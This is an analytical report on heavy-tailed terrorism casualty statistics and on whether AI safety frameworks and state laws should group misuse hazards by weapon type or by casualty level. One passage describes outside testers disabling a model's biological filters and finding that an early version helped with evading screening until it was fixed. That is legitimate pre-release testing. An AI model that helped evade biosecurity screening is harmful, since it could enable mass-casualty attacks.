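Their other argument for giving the power law priority, that it is the only one of these curves with a published mechanism for terrorism, doesn't work for the extreme tail. In the model of groups that merge and break up, the power law ends in an exponential cutoff, and in the model of planning against prevention, severity grows only to a finite limit. Both mechanisms support a power law over some range but are closer to a tapered curve than to an unlimited one.

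### Whether the intervals are wide enough

If a method for calculating 90% intervals works, about 90% of its intervals contain the true value. Cui and colleagues checked whether this held for Clauset and Woodard's code, using artificial records of 1,000 attacks. They drew some records from a pure power law, some from a generalized Pareto distribution and some from a mixture of real small attacks and power-law large ones. For each type they ran the code with the tail starting at 10 deaths and again with the start estimated, and repeated each of the six set-ups 1,000 times.

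In four set-ups, the intervals contained the true chance of a 9/11-sized attack about as often as they should. But they did so only 64% of the time with the mixture and a fixed start, and 71% of the time with the generalized Pareto distribution and an estimated start.

The problem found with the mixture is probably less severe for the real record, because each artificial record had fewer than 80 attacks in its tail, compared with 994 in the real one, and resampling usually works better with more data. The problem still matters because the mixture resembles the real record, and three of Clauset and Woodard's four main estimates use a fixed start. Estimating the start removed the problem, which is a reason to prefer the wider interval of 18% to 67% for the real record.

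The generalized Pareto result is harder to dismiss. The algorithm tended to start the tail at too low a value, which made the estimated tail too heavy. Several other commenters suspected the same error in the real estimates.

### A second database and errors in the counts

Clauset and Woodard repeated their analysis on 38,255 deadly attacks in the GTD from 1970 to 2007. The best power law started at 39 deaths and had an α of 2.91 ± 0.22, which implies a much thinner tail than in RAND-MIPT. It fit poorly (p < 0.1), perhaps because many death tolls are round numbers.

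Despite the thinner tail, the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack rose to 53%, with an interval of 12% to 85%. It rose partly because the GTD has nearly three times as many deadly attacks, and partly because the resampled records fell into two groups, a smaller one with an α near 2.93 and a larger one with an α near 2.4. The tail therefore looked thin or heavy depending on which attacks were in the sample.

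Clauset and Woodard take the high estimate as support for their view that 9/11 was not statistically unlikely. The estimate does support that view, but its interval runs from 12% to 85%, so it barely narrows down the probability.

Rounding seems to be a smaller problem in RAND-MIPT. Reich and Porter's count implies that about 140 of the 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths killed exactly 10 people. A power law over whole numbers with an α of 2.4 would give about 130, so there is little sign that the compilers rounded tolls to 10.

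Other errors don't show up in such checks. Schoenberg notes that many recorded attacks could equally count as battles or acts of war. Gill points out that the databases mainly contain attacks that took place, although terrorists cancel or change some plans and governments don't always report the plots they stop. He also compared death tolls in four datasets and found that their distributions differed so much in shape that he doubts one type of curve could fit them all.

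Gill also questions measuring attacks by deaths. In May 2013, two men killed an off-duty soldier in London, and the attack got far more attention in Western countries than bombings in Iraq that killed 449 people a week earlier. This is a good objection to treating deaths as a measure of terror, but it matters less for a policy meant to prevent mass deaths.

The RAND-MIPT analysis is much stronger evidence about the tail of terrorist attacks than Chatterjee and Chakrabarti's comparison with wars, which appears to count against a heavy tail. They found power-law tails in three databases of wars and conflicts, with exponents between 1.54 and 1.64, but not in terrorist attacks. Their terrorism data came from a Wikipedia list of violent events ranked by death toll, which covers notable attacks rather than a representative sample, and they report neither an exponent nor a test for these data.

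### Whether the process is stable

The 2013 estimates also assume that the underlying process does not change over time, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Mohtadi and Murshid found that the highest one-day death toll in each half-year grew by an average of 6.8% a year between 1968 and the start of 2006. Models with a distribution that shifts over time fit these maximums much better than a model with a fixed one.

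They also looked for sudden breaks. The first came around 1979, the year of the rebel siege of the Grand Mosque in Mecca, which they describe as the first attack of its era to kill more than 100 people. They found a small break around 1991, at the end of the Cold War, and a larger one in 1998, when the database began to include domestic attacks. After the Mecca siege they count 33 attacks with more than 100 deaths: five in the 1980s, 11 in the 1990s and 17 from 2000 to the start of 2006. The rate rose from one every two years to almost three a year, though part of the rise is probably because the database added domestic attacks.

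A trend makes the tail harder to estimate, because a run of deadly attacks can come from either a heavy tail or a rising average. A model with little trend can fit such a run only if its tail is heavy, while a model with a strong trend can fit it with a thinner tail but predicts more danger in later years. Depending on the model, Mohtadi and Murshid's estimate of the yearly chance of a day with 1,000 deaths from terrorism ranges from 0% to 24%. For a day with 10,000 deaths, it ranges from 0% to 6%.

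Gill suspects that the record mixes several eras of terrorism. Domestic terrorism in Western Europe declined sharply after groups such as the Provisional IRA stopped fighting, while Chechen attacks became common after the Soviet Union collapsed. White uses the assassination of American presidents to show how hard it is to forecast from past rates. A forecaster in 1864 would have expected none in the next 40 years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902, going by those 40 years, would have expected five in the twentieth century, but there was one.

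White also warns that the same risk can sound larger or smaller depending on the period it is stated over. He converts 11–35% over 40 years into about 1 in 100,000 per day. That is right for the lower end of the range, but the upper end is about 1 in 34,000 per day.

Clauset and Woodard accept that stationarity can't hold over very long periods or within individual conflicts. They think it holds well enough worldwide, because local changes are roughly independent and tend to average out. They support this by showing that international attacks before 1998 give a fairly similar estimate, 48% with an interval of 31% to 61%. In the rejoinder they also point out that the worldwide distribution is smooth, even though each attack depends so much on chance and circumstance. But as Schoenberg notes, death tolls could follow a power law whether or not the attacks are independent, so a smooth curve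 is not evidence of independence.

Newer methods drop the assumption of a constant rate. In *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process*, Ross and Markwick (2026) model extreme events that come in clusters, as aftershocks follow an earthquake. The rate of extreme events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + κ Σ h(t − t_i),

where μ is a background rate, the sum covers all earlier extreme events at times t_i, and h describes how the influence of each one fades. The parameter κ is the average number of further events that each event triggers directly. With a κ of 0.55, as in their simulations, a background event leads to an average of 2.2 events including itself.

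The severities within each cluster follow a generalized Pareto distribution whose scale is specific to that cluster, so some periods can be deadlier than others. All clusters share one shape parameter, ξ, because most contain too few events to estimate it separately. On four real datasets, including one on terrorism, this model predicted held-out events better than simpler versions did.

The model is less informative about the far tail because its estimate of ξ depends partly on the prior distribution. Ross and Markwick use a prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An α of 2.4 corresponds to a ξ of 0.71, which is more than three standard deviations from the centre. Unless the data are plentiful, this prior will pull the estimate towards a thin tail.

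*Spatio-Temporal Extreme Event Modeling of Terror Insurgencies* (Patel, Shand and colleagues, 2021) models attacks in Afghanistan at a rate that varies by place as well as time. It uses one distribution for attacks below a casualty threshold and a heavy-tailed one for attacks above it. The threshold that fit best was just two casualties, so ordinary attacks largely determine the shape of the fitted tail. The model could help predict where and when attacks will cluster, but it doesn't add to the small number of very large attacks on record.

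### The forecast for 2012–2021

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance that at least one attack between 2012 and 2021 would kill 2,749 or more people. They considered three possible numbers of deadly attacks per year.

| Scenario | Deadly attacks per year | Log-normal | Stretched exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 400 | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Status quo | 2,000 | 19% | 31% | 46% |
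| Pessimistic | 10,000 | 64% | 82% | 94% |

The number of attacks matters even more than the choice of curve. In the decade before the forecast, deadly attacks ranged from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Mohler thought the status quo scenario was the most likely. He fitted a model in which the rate of attacks drifts randomly but tends to return to an average, and it predicted 1,000 to 3,000 attacks over the decade with at least 10 deaths each. The status quo scenario implies about 1,650.

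There were probably more attacks than in the status quo scenario, at least until 2018. Gill counts just over 104,000 attacks in the GTD up to 2011, and Patel and colleagues count more than 190,000 up to 2018, a difference of about 86,000 in seven years. About 39% of the attacks recorded up to 2007 were deadly. If that share stayed the same, there were about 4,800 deadly attacks a year from 2012 to 2018, more than twice the status quo figure. The comparison is rough because the forecast used RAND-MIPT and START changed how it collected data in 2012.

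With that many attacks, the chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack in those seven years alone would be about 30% under the log-normal, 46% under the stretched exponential and 65% under the power law. Under the usual counting rules, none happened in the whole decade. The deadliest single attack was probably the Islamic State's massacre of Iraqi cadets near Tikrit in June 2014, which killed roughly 1,500 to 1,700 people. The group's assault on the Yazidis of Sinjar that August killed about 3,000 by some estimates, but it lasted days and spanned many villages, so most databases would not count it as one attack.

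A decade without a 9/11-sized attack is expected under the log-normal and unsurprising under the power law, so it favours the log-normal by only about 2 to 1. The New York attack favoured the power law by about 2.7 to 1, and the two nearly cancel out.

The Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 came after the forecast period. It killed about 1,200 people and would be one of the deadliest terrorist attacks on record if counted as a single event. START requires an incident to be continuous in time and place, so under its rule the attack would be many incidents, the largest at a music festival where more than 350 people died.

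Even if counted as a single event, this attack would barely change the power law. Adding it (1,200 deaths) and the Tikrit massacre (1,600 deaths) to the 994 attacks in the RAND-MIPT tail would lower α from 2.40 to 2.38 and raise the chance of a 9/11-sized attack over 40 years from 32% to 34%. The effect would be smaller still in a proper update, which would also add all the less severe attacks since 2007.

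The later attacks matter much more for the thinnest tail in the dispute. Under Reich and Porter's fit, only about one in a million attacks with more than 100 deaths would kill 1,200 or more people. That share would be a few in 1,000 at most even with ξ at the top of their interval, compared with about 1 in 32 under the power law. Two such attacks within a decade would therefore be strong evidence against a tail that ends near 3,300 deaths. However, large armed forces carried out both, and RAND-MIPT leaves out some massacres of this kind, such as the one in Rwanda in 1994. A researcher who excludes the two attacks could keep the thin tail.

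### The part of the average that no record shows

The largest events in a heavy tail contribute much of the average, so a record too short to include them usually gives an average that is too low.

The size of this error depends on α. With 994 attacks and an α of 2.4, the largest attack would typically kill about 1,400 people. Attacks larger than that account for 14% of the true average, and a typical record misses them. With an α of 2.2, close to the value in some of Clauset and Woodard's resampled records, the missing share is nearly a third.

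The error is much larger for wars. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, by Cirillo and Taleb, covers 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They scaled the death tolls to today's population, then used the method described above for epidemics, with the world population of 7.2 billion as the cap. Their estimate of the true average, called the shadow mean, is at least 1.5 times the average in the record.

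A simpler calculation shows why the gap can be so wide. If war deaths follow a power law with an α of 1.6 from 3,000 deaths up to the cap, the deadliest of 565 wars would typically kill about 115 million people. Wars larger than that would account for about four-fifths of the true average death toll. This calculation overstates the problem because it assumes that the power law continues unchanged until everyone is dead.

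Historical death tolls are often little more than guesses. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China may have killed 13 million people or a tenth as many. Historians also group separate wars under one name, such as the Hundred Years' War. To allow for the uncertainty in the death tolls, Cirillo and Taleb replaced each one with a random value between its lowest and highest estimates, and the exponent hardly changed. They report that their conclusions would also hold if a third of the data were missing.

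Researchers found no trend in how often very destructive wars occurred over the past 500 years, and therefore reject the claim that war has declined. But a decline is also hard to rule out, because these wars are so rare that a change in their frequency could take centuries to show. A few decades without a catastrophe are therefore weak evidence about the extreme tail of both war and terrorism.

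## The case for sorting AI hazards by weapon type

An AI developer can test whether its model helps people make a particular weapon, even though the casualty record cannot show how likely the largest attacks are. A developer that sorts hazards by weapon type can therefore take precautions without first settling the dispute over that likelihood. Leading AI companies already sort misuse roughly this way.

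### How companies divide up misuse

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which model capabilities call for extra precautions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the frameworks of the forum's members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six covered at least two of three domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyber attacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

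The forum considers these frameworks most useful for risks where the AI system adds danger beyond existing tools such as search engines, the harm is severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it happens very fast or can't be undone. The weapon categories are a practical way of applying these criteria, which concern AI uplift and severity rather than weapons.

The latest frameworks from three of the companies are more detailed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective from July) has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and risks from AI research and misaligned systems.

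| Company | Weapon or attack categories | Lower threshold for weapons | Upper threshold for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make known weapons | Replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cyber | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats | Helping experts create highly dangerous new threats, or making a biological threat without human intervention |
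| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; manipulation | Material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

OpenAI's categories may soon change. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for models released in November, still uses the same three categories.

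Nuclear and radiological weapons have become less prominent in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. OpenAI originally tracked all CBRN threats as one category, and Anthropic's thresholds covered all CBRN weapons as recently as May 2025. Both companies' main frameworks now name only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting legal requirements in California and the European Union, does include a CBRN category, but OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. It points out that nuclear weapons require fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study their development without classified information.

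Two of the three companies also use severity to separate levels within a weapon category. Google DeepMind does so openly, and Anthropic does so in a footnote that ties its upper threshold to weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A chemical weapon could hardly do that much harm because it doesn't spread from person to person, so in practice the threshold mostly covers contagious agents. Novelty is an imperfect sign of severity. Smallpox, for example, is a known agent that could cause a pandemic, but help with making it seems to fall under Anthropic's lower threshold.

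### Testing before anyone is harmed

The strongest argument for weapon categories is that developers can test models against them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares several ways to decide when a model needs more safeguards. A risk threshold sets an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm, while a capability threshold specifies something dangerous that the model can do. The forum says capability thresholds measure risk less directly but are easier to apply.

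The terrorism statistics support this judgement. Even with 40 years of data, researchers' estimates of the chance of a 9/11-sized attack over that period ranged from almost zero to 56%. A developer that had to estimate how much its model changed that chance would face uncertainty about the model's effect as well as about the chance itself.

Making a weapon requires specific steps, and a tester can check each one. For biological weapons, the forum suggests testing whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at five tasks:

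- generating or judging ideas for a biological threat
- acquiring materials and equipment
- designing and formulating the weapon, including fixing failed laboratory procedures
- releasing it
- carrying out biological research autonomously.

These tests tell a developer little about sarin, which requires different materials and skills, and still less about a truck bomb.

Testing for a specific hazard can lead to a fix before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of OpenAI's latest flagship model. The testers got access on 26 October, three weeks before the public release. They turned off the separate biological filters that normally surround the model and asked it for help with evading screening. An early version rarely refused. After the testers reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The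 version with all its safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in one layer of protection. A general estimate of how many deaths the model might contribute to would have been very unlikely to reveal this flaw.

Testers can also use harmless substitutes for dangerous work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated laboratory exercise in which the model had to modify the DNA of benign organisms. Another test used 21 unpublished experimental results from academics to measure how well the model predicted which biological hypotheses an experiment would support. Neither test requires building a weapon, but a model that does well on them might still be of little use to an attacker.

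The main weakness of the argument is this gap between test results and real attacks. The forum acknowledges that information alone may not be enough to make a biological weapon, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. Companies haven't agreed on how much help counts as "significant", or what to compare it with. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's was the online resources of 2023. Trials in which people attempt laboratory work with and without AI can narrow the gap, but they don't measure casualties either.

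Testability can also bias the choice of hazards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five criteria for a capability worth tracking: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Measurability is a sensible requirement for a testing programme, but it does not indicate how dangerous a hazard is. Before 2001, few people would have thought to write a test for the use of airliners as weapons.

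### Safeguards for a particular weapon

When a developer finds a danger specific to one type of weapon, it can often build a safeguard for that type. Anthropic's protections for known chemical and biological weapons include classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous exchanges, with exemptions for trusted users. The exemptions matter because much of the knowledge behind biological weapons also helps people develop medicines. A filter for anything that might contribute to a mass-casualty attack would have to cover much of ordinary chemistry, engineering and logistics, and block many more legitimate users.

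Separate categories also let a company strengthen the safeguards for one hazard without strengthening all of them. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as having High capability in the biological and chemical domain, which activated the safeguards for that domain, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

OpenAI's later models have different ratings in different categories. *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models are also Critical for cybersecurity but only High for biological and chemical capabilities. A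 single overall rating would either leave the cyber safeguards too weak or make the biological ones stricter than OpenAI thinks necessary.

However, some of the most important safeguards don't depend on the weapon. If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, they can remove its safeguards against every kind of misuse. Google DeepMind recommends the same level of security against theft for CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation, though for different reasons. It considers some CBRN threats hard to defend against, while automated defences might limit the damage from cyber attacks. Monitoring also protects against several hazards at once. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models checks every token, or fragment of text, and adds roughly 20% to computing costs.

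Casualty statistics suggest that a weapon-specific safeguard would be worthwhile even if attackers responded by choosing another weapon. Under Clauset and colleagues' fits, about 3.2% of chemical and biological attacks that harm anyone cause at least 1,000 casualties, compared with about 0.09% of bombings. If every would-be chemical attacker switched to explosives and carried out the same number of attacks, this group would cause about 37 times fewer attacks of that size. The benefit would be smaller if severity counted only deaths, and it could disappear if more plots succeeded because bombs were much easier to make.

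### What weapon type reveals about the tail

Chemical and biological weapons account for only 0.2% of the attacks in the 2007 analysis, but the fitted curves imply that they account for 47% of the expected attacks with at least 10,000 casualties. A developer that set its priorities by the number of past attacks could therefore neglect almost half of the expected attacks on that scale.

The 47% is far less precise than it looks, because it rests on only 19 attacks. Suppose the curves for all other weapons are exactly right, and only the exponent for chemical and biological weapons changes:

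| Assumption about chemical and biological attacks | α | Their share of attacks with 10,000 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error below the estimate | 1.3 | 85% |
| Central estimate | 1.5 | 47% |
| Tokyo sarin attack left out | 1.63 | 20% |
| One standard error above the estimate | 1.7 | 12% |

Even if chemical and biological weapons make up only 12% of the extreme tail, that is about 70 times their share of all attacks. A chemical or biological attack that harms anyone therefore appears much more likely than an average attack to become extreme. That is enough to justify giving these weapons their own category, but not to decide how much of a safety budget to spend on them. These figures cannot show whether they make up most of the extreme tail or a small part of it.

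The CBRN category is also a problem, because the evidence from the 19 attacks is mostly about chemicals. A developer that treats their heavy tail as evidence about CBRN weapons in general is extending that evidence to pathogens, radioactive materials and nuclear bombs.

For chemical and biological weapons, the cap depends mainly on whether the agent is contagious, which doesn't quite match the division between chemical and biological. Anthrax is biological but doesn't normally spread from person to person, so an anthrax release is more like a toxic cloud than a pandemic. If the aim is to separate hazards by how bad they could get, "contagious" and "not contagious" would be better categories than "biological" and "chemical".

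Physical limits are therefore a better reason than fitted exponents for sorting AI hazards by weapon type, although they don't determine how often anyone would succeed in causing extreme harm.

The casualty statistics can't show whether cyber attacks need their own category. None of Clauset and colleagues' six weapon groups covers cyber attacks, and much of the harm might be economic. The case for a separate category therefore depends on testing and safeguards alone.

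### Weapons that the categories leave out

None of the three frameworks above has a separate category for explosives, fire or firearms. But Clauset and Woodard estimate that these weapons account for about 89% of the expected attacks with 2,749 or more deaths, and chemical and biological weapons for about 3%.

One defence of the omission is that AI uplift matters more than historical risk. People already know how to shoot people and set fires, so a model that explains how to buy petrol adds nothing. This is the forum's first criterion, heightened marginal risk, and a good reason to leave out most attacks with guns or fire. It is less convincing for explosives, since building a large bomb that works takes some skill.

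A little uplift for common weapons could matter as much as a lot of uplift for rare ones. Suppose AI made attacks with explosives, fire and firearms 10% more common without changing how deadly they are. Chemical and biological attacks would have to become about four times as common to add the same expected number of attacks with 2,749 or more deaths.

For attacks with at least 10,000 casualties, however, a 10% increase in attacks with all other weapons would have the same effect as an increase of only about 11% in chemical and biological attacks, using the central estimate of 1.5 for α. Omitting ordinary weapons is therefore a serious gap in a policy meant to prevent attacks that kill a few thousand people, but it hardly matters in one meant to prevent attacks that kill hundreds of thousands, because guns and ordinary bombs can't plausibly kill that many in one attack.

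Companies could add an explosives category and keep sorting hazards by weapon. But a longer list would still miss any weapon nobody had thought to include, and each new category requires its own tests, experts and filters.

### Whether pandemics should come first

A developer that sorts by weapon must still decide which weapons to test first. In a TIME essay, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that AI companies and the institutions around them focus too much on a lone terrorist who releases a virus. They think that states and organised groups get too little scrutiny as a result, as do chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that aren't contagious.

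Their main argument is that building and using sarin takes different steps from building and using a virus, so a model's results on pandemic tests are a poor guide to whether it would help with sarin. They add that supposedly lesser weapons such as sarin could still kill many people and devastate communities. Some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but don't report in detail on chemical or improvised explosive attacks.

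OpenAI's recent reports fit this criticism. In the GPT-6.2 system card, the section on biological and chemical capabilities has headings for tests of High and Critical biological capabilities, but none for chemical ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", on subjects such as virology and protein function, and all eight appear to be biological, though that model is designed for the life sciences and so isn't typical. Still, the emphasis on biology is statistically odd, because the evidence for a heavy tail comes almost entirely from chemical attacks.

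The complaint about lone terrorists is less convincing now because Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, three months after the essay appeared. The threshold now refers to a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes.

Hersman and Nelson also warn that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical or explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. Safeguards that respond only to pandemic threats would then miss the early signs. This is plausible, but attackers don't always progress in that order. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo attack, tried to use botulinum toxin and anthrax before it turned to sarin, which is a reason to watch for both chemical and biological attempts.

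OpenAI takes the position in its governance framework that the largest possible harm should come first. It gives priority to biological tests because biological threats could be more severe.

The terrorist attacks in the 2007 analysis killed roughly 1,000 people a year. An engineered pandemic that killed 10 million people would cause as many deaths a year on average if it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. If AI doubled that chance, expected deaths would rise by as much as if all the terrorism in the record doubled.

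But nobody knows whether the yearly chance is close to 1 in 10,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of the risk of extinction from biotechnology differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and the risk of a smaller pandemic is almost as hard to estimate. At a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million, the expected toll would be one death a year, and chemical weapons and explosives would deserve far more attention than pandemics.

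The reply gives a good reason to test for pandemic risks first and spend more on preventing them, but not to skip tests for chemical weapons and explosives. A company can run both sets of tests, and a chemical test costs very little compared with training a leading model.

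## The case for setting AI hazard categories by casualty level

Attackers may use a weapon that a developer hasn't tested for, no matter how many it tests for. A casualty threshold avoids this gap because it can cover any attack that harms enough people, whatever the means. Three American states and at least two AI companies have adopted such thresholds since 2025, but most of these thresholds apply only to certain weapons or kinds of conduct, so they lose part of this advantage.

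### The levels in laws and company frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a highly capable model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, and Illinois's SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, uses the same casualty threshold.

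The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the final amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and Illinois's governor signed that state's law in July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

OpenAI uses two casualty levels. Its Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets legal requirements, sets the level at more than 50 deaths.

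| Law or framework | Level | What counts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 | Deaths and serious injuries | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 50 | Deaths and serious injuries | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | Deaths and serious injuries | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 | Deaths | In use |
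| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands | Deaths and grave injuries | In use, but OpenAI is rewriting it |
| xAI, Frontier AI Framework | None | – | Earlier versions had a level |

Each of the five levels has an alternative threshold for economic damage, which is $1 billion for the first four and hundreds of billions of dollars for the fifth.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, used to have a level of its own. In August 2025, xAI (2025) focused on risks of more than 100 deaths from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. In December, xAI replaced this with California's definition. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June has no casualty number.

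Whether serious injuries count matters for chemical weapons. By Vale's figures, the Tokyo sarin attack killed 12 people and severely poisoned 54. Those 66 people exceed the level in the three state laws, but 12 deaths are far below even OpenAI's lower level. The difference may not matter legally, because the same OpenAI document also adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk.

Counting injuries also increases the number of attacks that qualify. The RAND-MIPT database lists 103 attacks with more than 50 deaths between 1968 and 2007, or 2.6 a year. Clauset and colleagues' fit for casualties implies about 11 attacks a year with more than 50 deaths and injuries combined. The laws leave out minor injuries, so the number of attacks a year that meet their threshold is somewhere between these two rates.

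### Why severity might matter more than the weapon

A death from a truck bomb is as bad as a death from sarin. If a model adds as many expected deaths through truck bombs as through sarin, the two risks seem to deserve the same precautions. Hazard categories based on weapon type depart from this principle whenever they leave out a common weapon, and the leading companies' frameworks leave out explosives, fire and firearms.

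A casualty level can also cover means of attack that nobody has thought to list. Suppose AI models had existed in 2000. A developer's list of dangerous weapons would almost certainly have left out airliners. A rule against helping with any attack that could kill 1,000 people would have covered them, but only if someone at the company had realised that a hijacking could kill that many.

The third argument is that when casualties are heavy-tailed, a few attacks cause much of the harm, so a developer that prevents those few could save many lives without restricting most uses of its models. The strength of this argument depends on α and on the casualty level the developer chooses.

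### How much harm lies above each level

The share of the tail's deaths that come from attacks killing at least T people is the integral of severity times frequency, x × x^(−α), from T upwards, divided by the same integral from 10 deaths, where the tail starts. If α is above 2, this gives the formula used earlier:

(T / 10)^(2−α).

The formula fails if α is 2 or less, because the integral is then infinite. Real attacks have a cap, H, and for an α below 2 the share becomes

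(H^(2−α) − T^(2−α)) / (H^(2−α) − 10^(2−α)).

The table shows the shares for three values of α. The attack counts use an α of 2.4 and the 994 attacks in RAND-MIPT that killed at least 10 people.

| Deaths in one attack | Expected attacks, 1968–2007 | Share of deaths, α = 2.4 | Share of deaths, α = 2.2 | Share of deaths, α = 1.8, cap of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 104 | 53% | 72% | 96% |
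| 100 or more | 40 | 40% | 63% | 94% |
| 1,000 or more | 1.6 | 16% | 40% | 83% |
| 10,000 or more | 0.06 | 6% | 25% | 67% |

With an α of 2.4, attacks with 50 or more deaths would occur about 2.6 times a year, those with 100 or more about once a year, and those with 1,000 or more about once every 25 years. Deaths would be heavily concentrated in the largest attacks. Those with 1,000 or more deaths would cause 16% of the total, even though fewer than two would be expected in forty years.

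Most of the deaths, however, come from less severe attacks. Attacks that kill between 10 and 100 people cause 60% of the deaths in the tail, those that kill between 100 and 1,000 cause 24%, and those that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 cause about 10%.

The shares also leave out attacks that kill fewer than 10 people. The 7.5% of deadly attacks that kill at least 10 have a mean of 35 deaths, so they contribute about 2.6 deaths to the overall average of a little over four per deadly attack. Smaller attacks therefore cause roughly 40% of all deaths from terrorism. With those deaths included, attacks with 50 or more deaths cause about a third of the total, and attacks with 1,000 or more cause about a tenth.

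If α is 2, each tenfold step in attack size accounts for the same number of deaths, and below 2 the higher steps account for more. With an α of 1.8 and a cap of 1 million deaths per attack, two-thirds of the deaths come from attacks that kill 10,000 or more people. Raising the cap to 8 billion increases that share to 95%.

The statistical argument for a level of 1,000 or more deaths is therefore much stronger for contagious agents than for conventional terrorism. Most estimates of α are between about 1.3 and 1.6 for epidemic deaths, and above 2 for terrorist attacks as a whole. An α of 2.2 would strengthen the argument for terrorism too, but it implies around 140 attacks with 50 or more deaths, well above the number on record. A physical limit on the deaths from a conventional attack would weaken the argument. With an α of 2.4, a limit of 10,000 would reduce the share of deaths from attacks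 that kill 1,000 or more people from 16% to 10%.

The heavy tail is the best statistical reason to set a high casualty level, but how heavy it is seems to depend on the weapon, so ignoring weapons altogether is a problem.

### Which weapons each level admits

A casualty level excludes some weapons in practice, even though it doesn't specify any. The table lists the most relevant attacks, accidents and acts of war whose death tolls reached each level.

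| Deaths | What has reached this level | What is unlikely to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | A lone gunman (Las Vegas, 60), a truck (Nice, 86), bombs, fires, armed groups | A few people with knives |
| 100 | Truck bombs (Oklahoma City, 168; Nairobi, 213), fires, large armed groups | A lone gunman or a single vehicle |
| 1,000 | Airliners (New York, about 2,750), large armed groups (Tikrit, at least 1,500), an industrial toxic release (Bhopal) | A single truck bomb |
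| 100,000 | A nuclear weapon (Hiroshima, by higher estimates), contagious agents (the Black Death) | Almost everything else |

A casualty level of 50 deaths barely separates hazards, because nearly every weapon can reach it, while so few weapons can reach 100,000 that a developer could just as well list them. A level between these, such as 1,000, excludes lone gunmen and most bombs but, unlike a list of weapons, still covers an attack like 9/11 that uses a method nobody has listed.

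OpenAI's higher level is in this middle range, which does not fit well with the chemical part of the company's category for biological and chemical weapons. In Castro-Delgado and colleagues' data on chemical terrorism, the deadliest attack killed 200 people, and the Tokyo attack caused only about 1,050 deaths and injuries, even counting moderate poisonings. Bhopal shows that a toxic release can kill thousands, so a chemical category is defensible, but the case for it depends on an attack much worse than any that terrorists have carried out.

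### Where to draw the line

A power law has no break between ordinary and catastrophic attacks, so it gives no basis for choosing a casualty threshold. With an exponent (α) of 2.4, the number of attacks falls by 62% each time the minimum death toll doubles, whether from 50 to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000.

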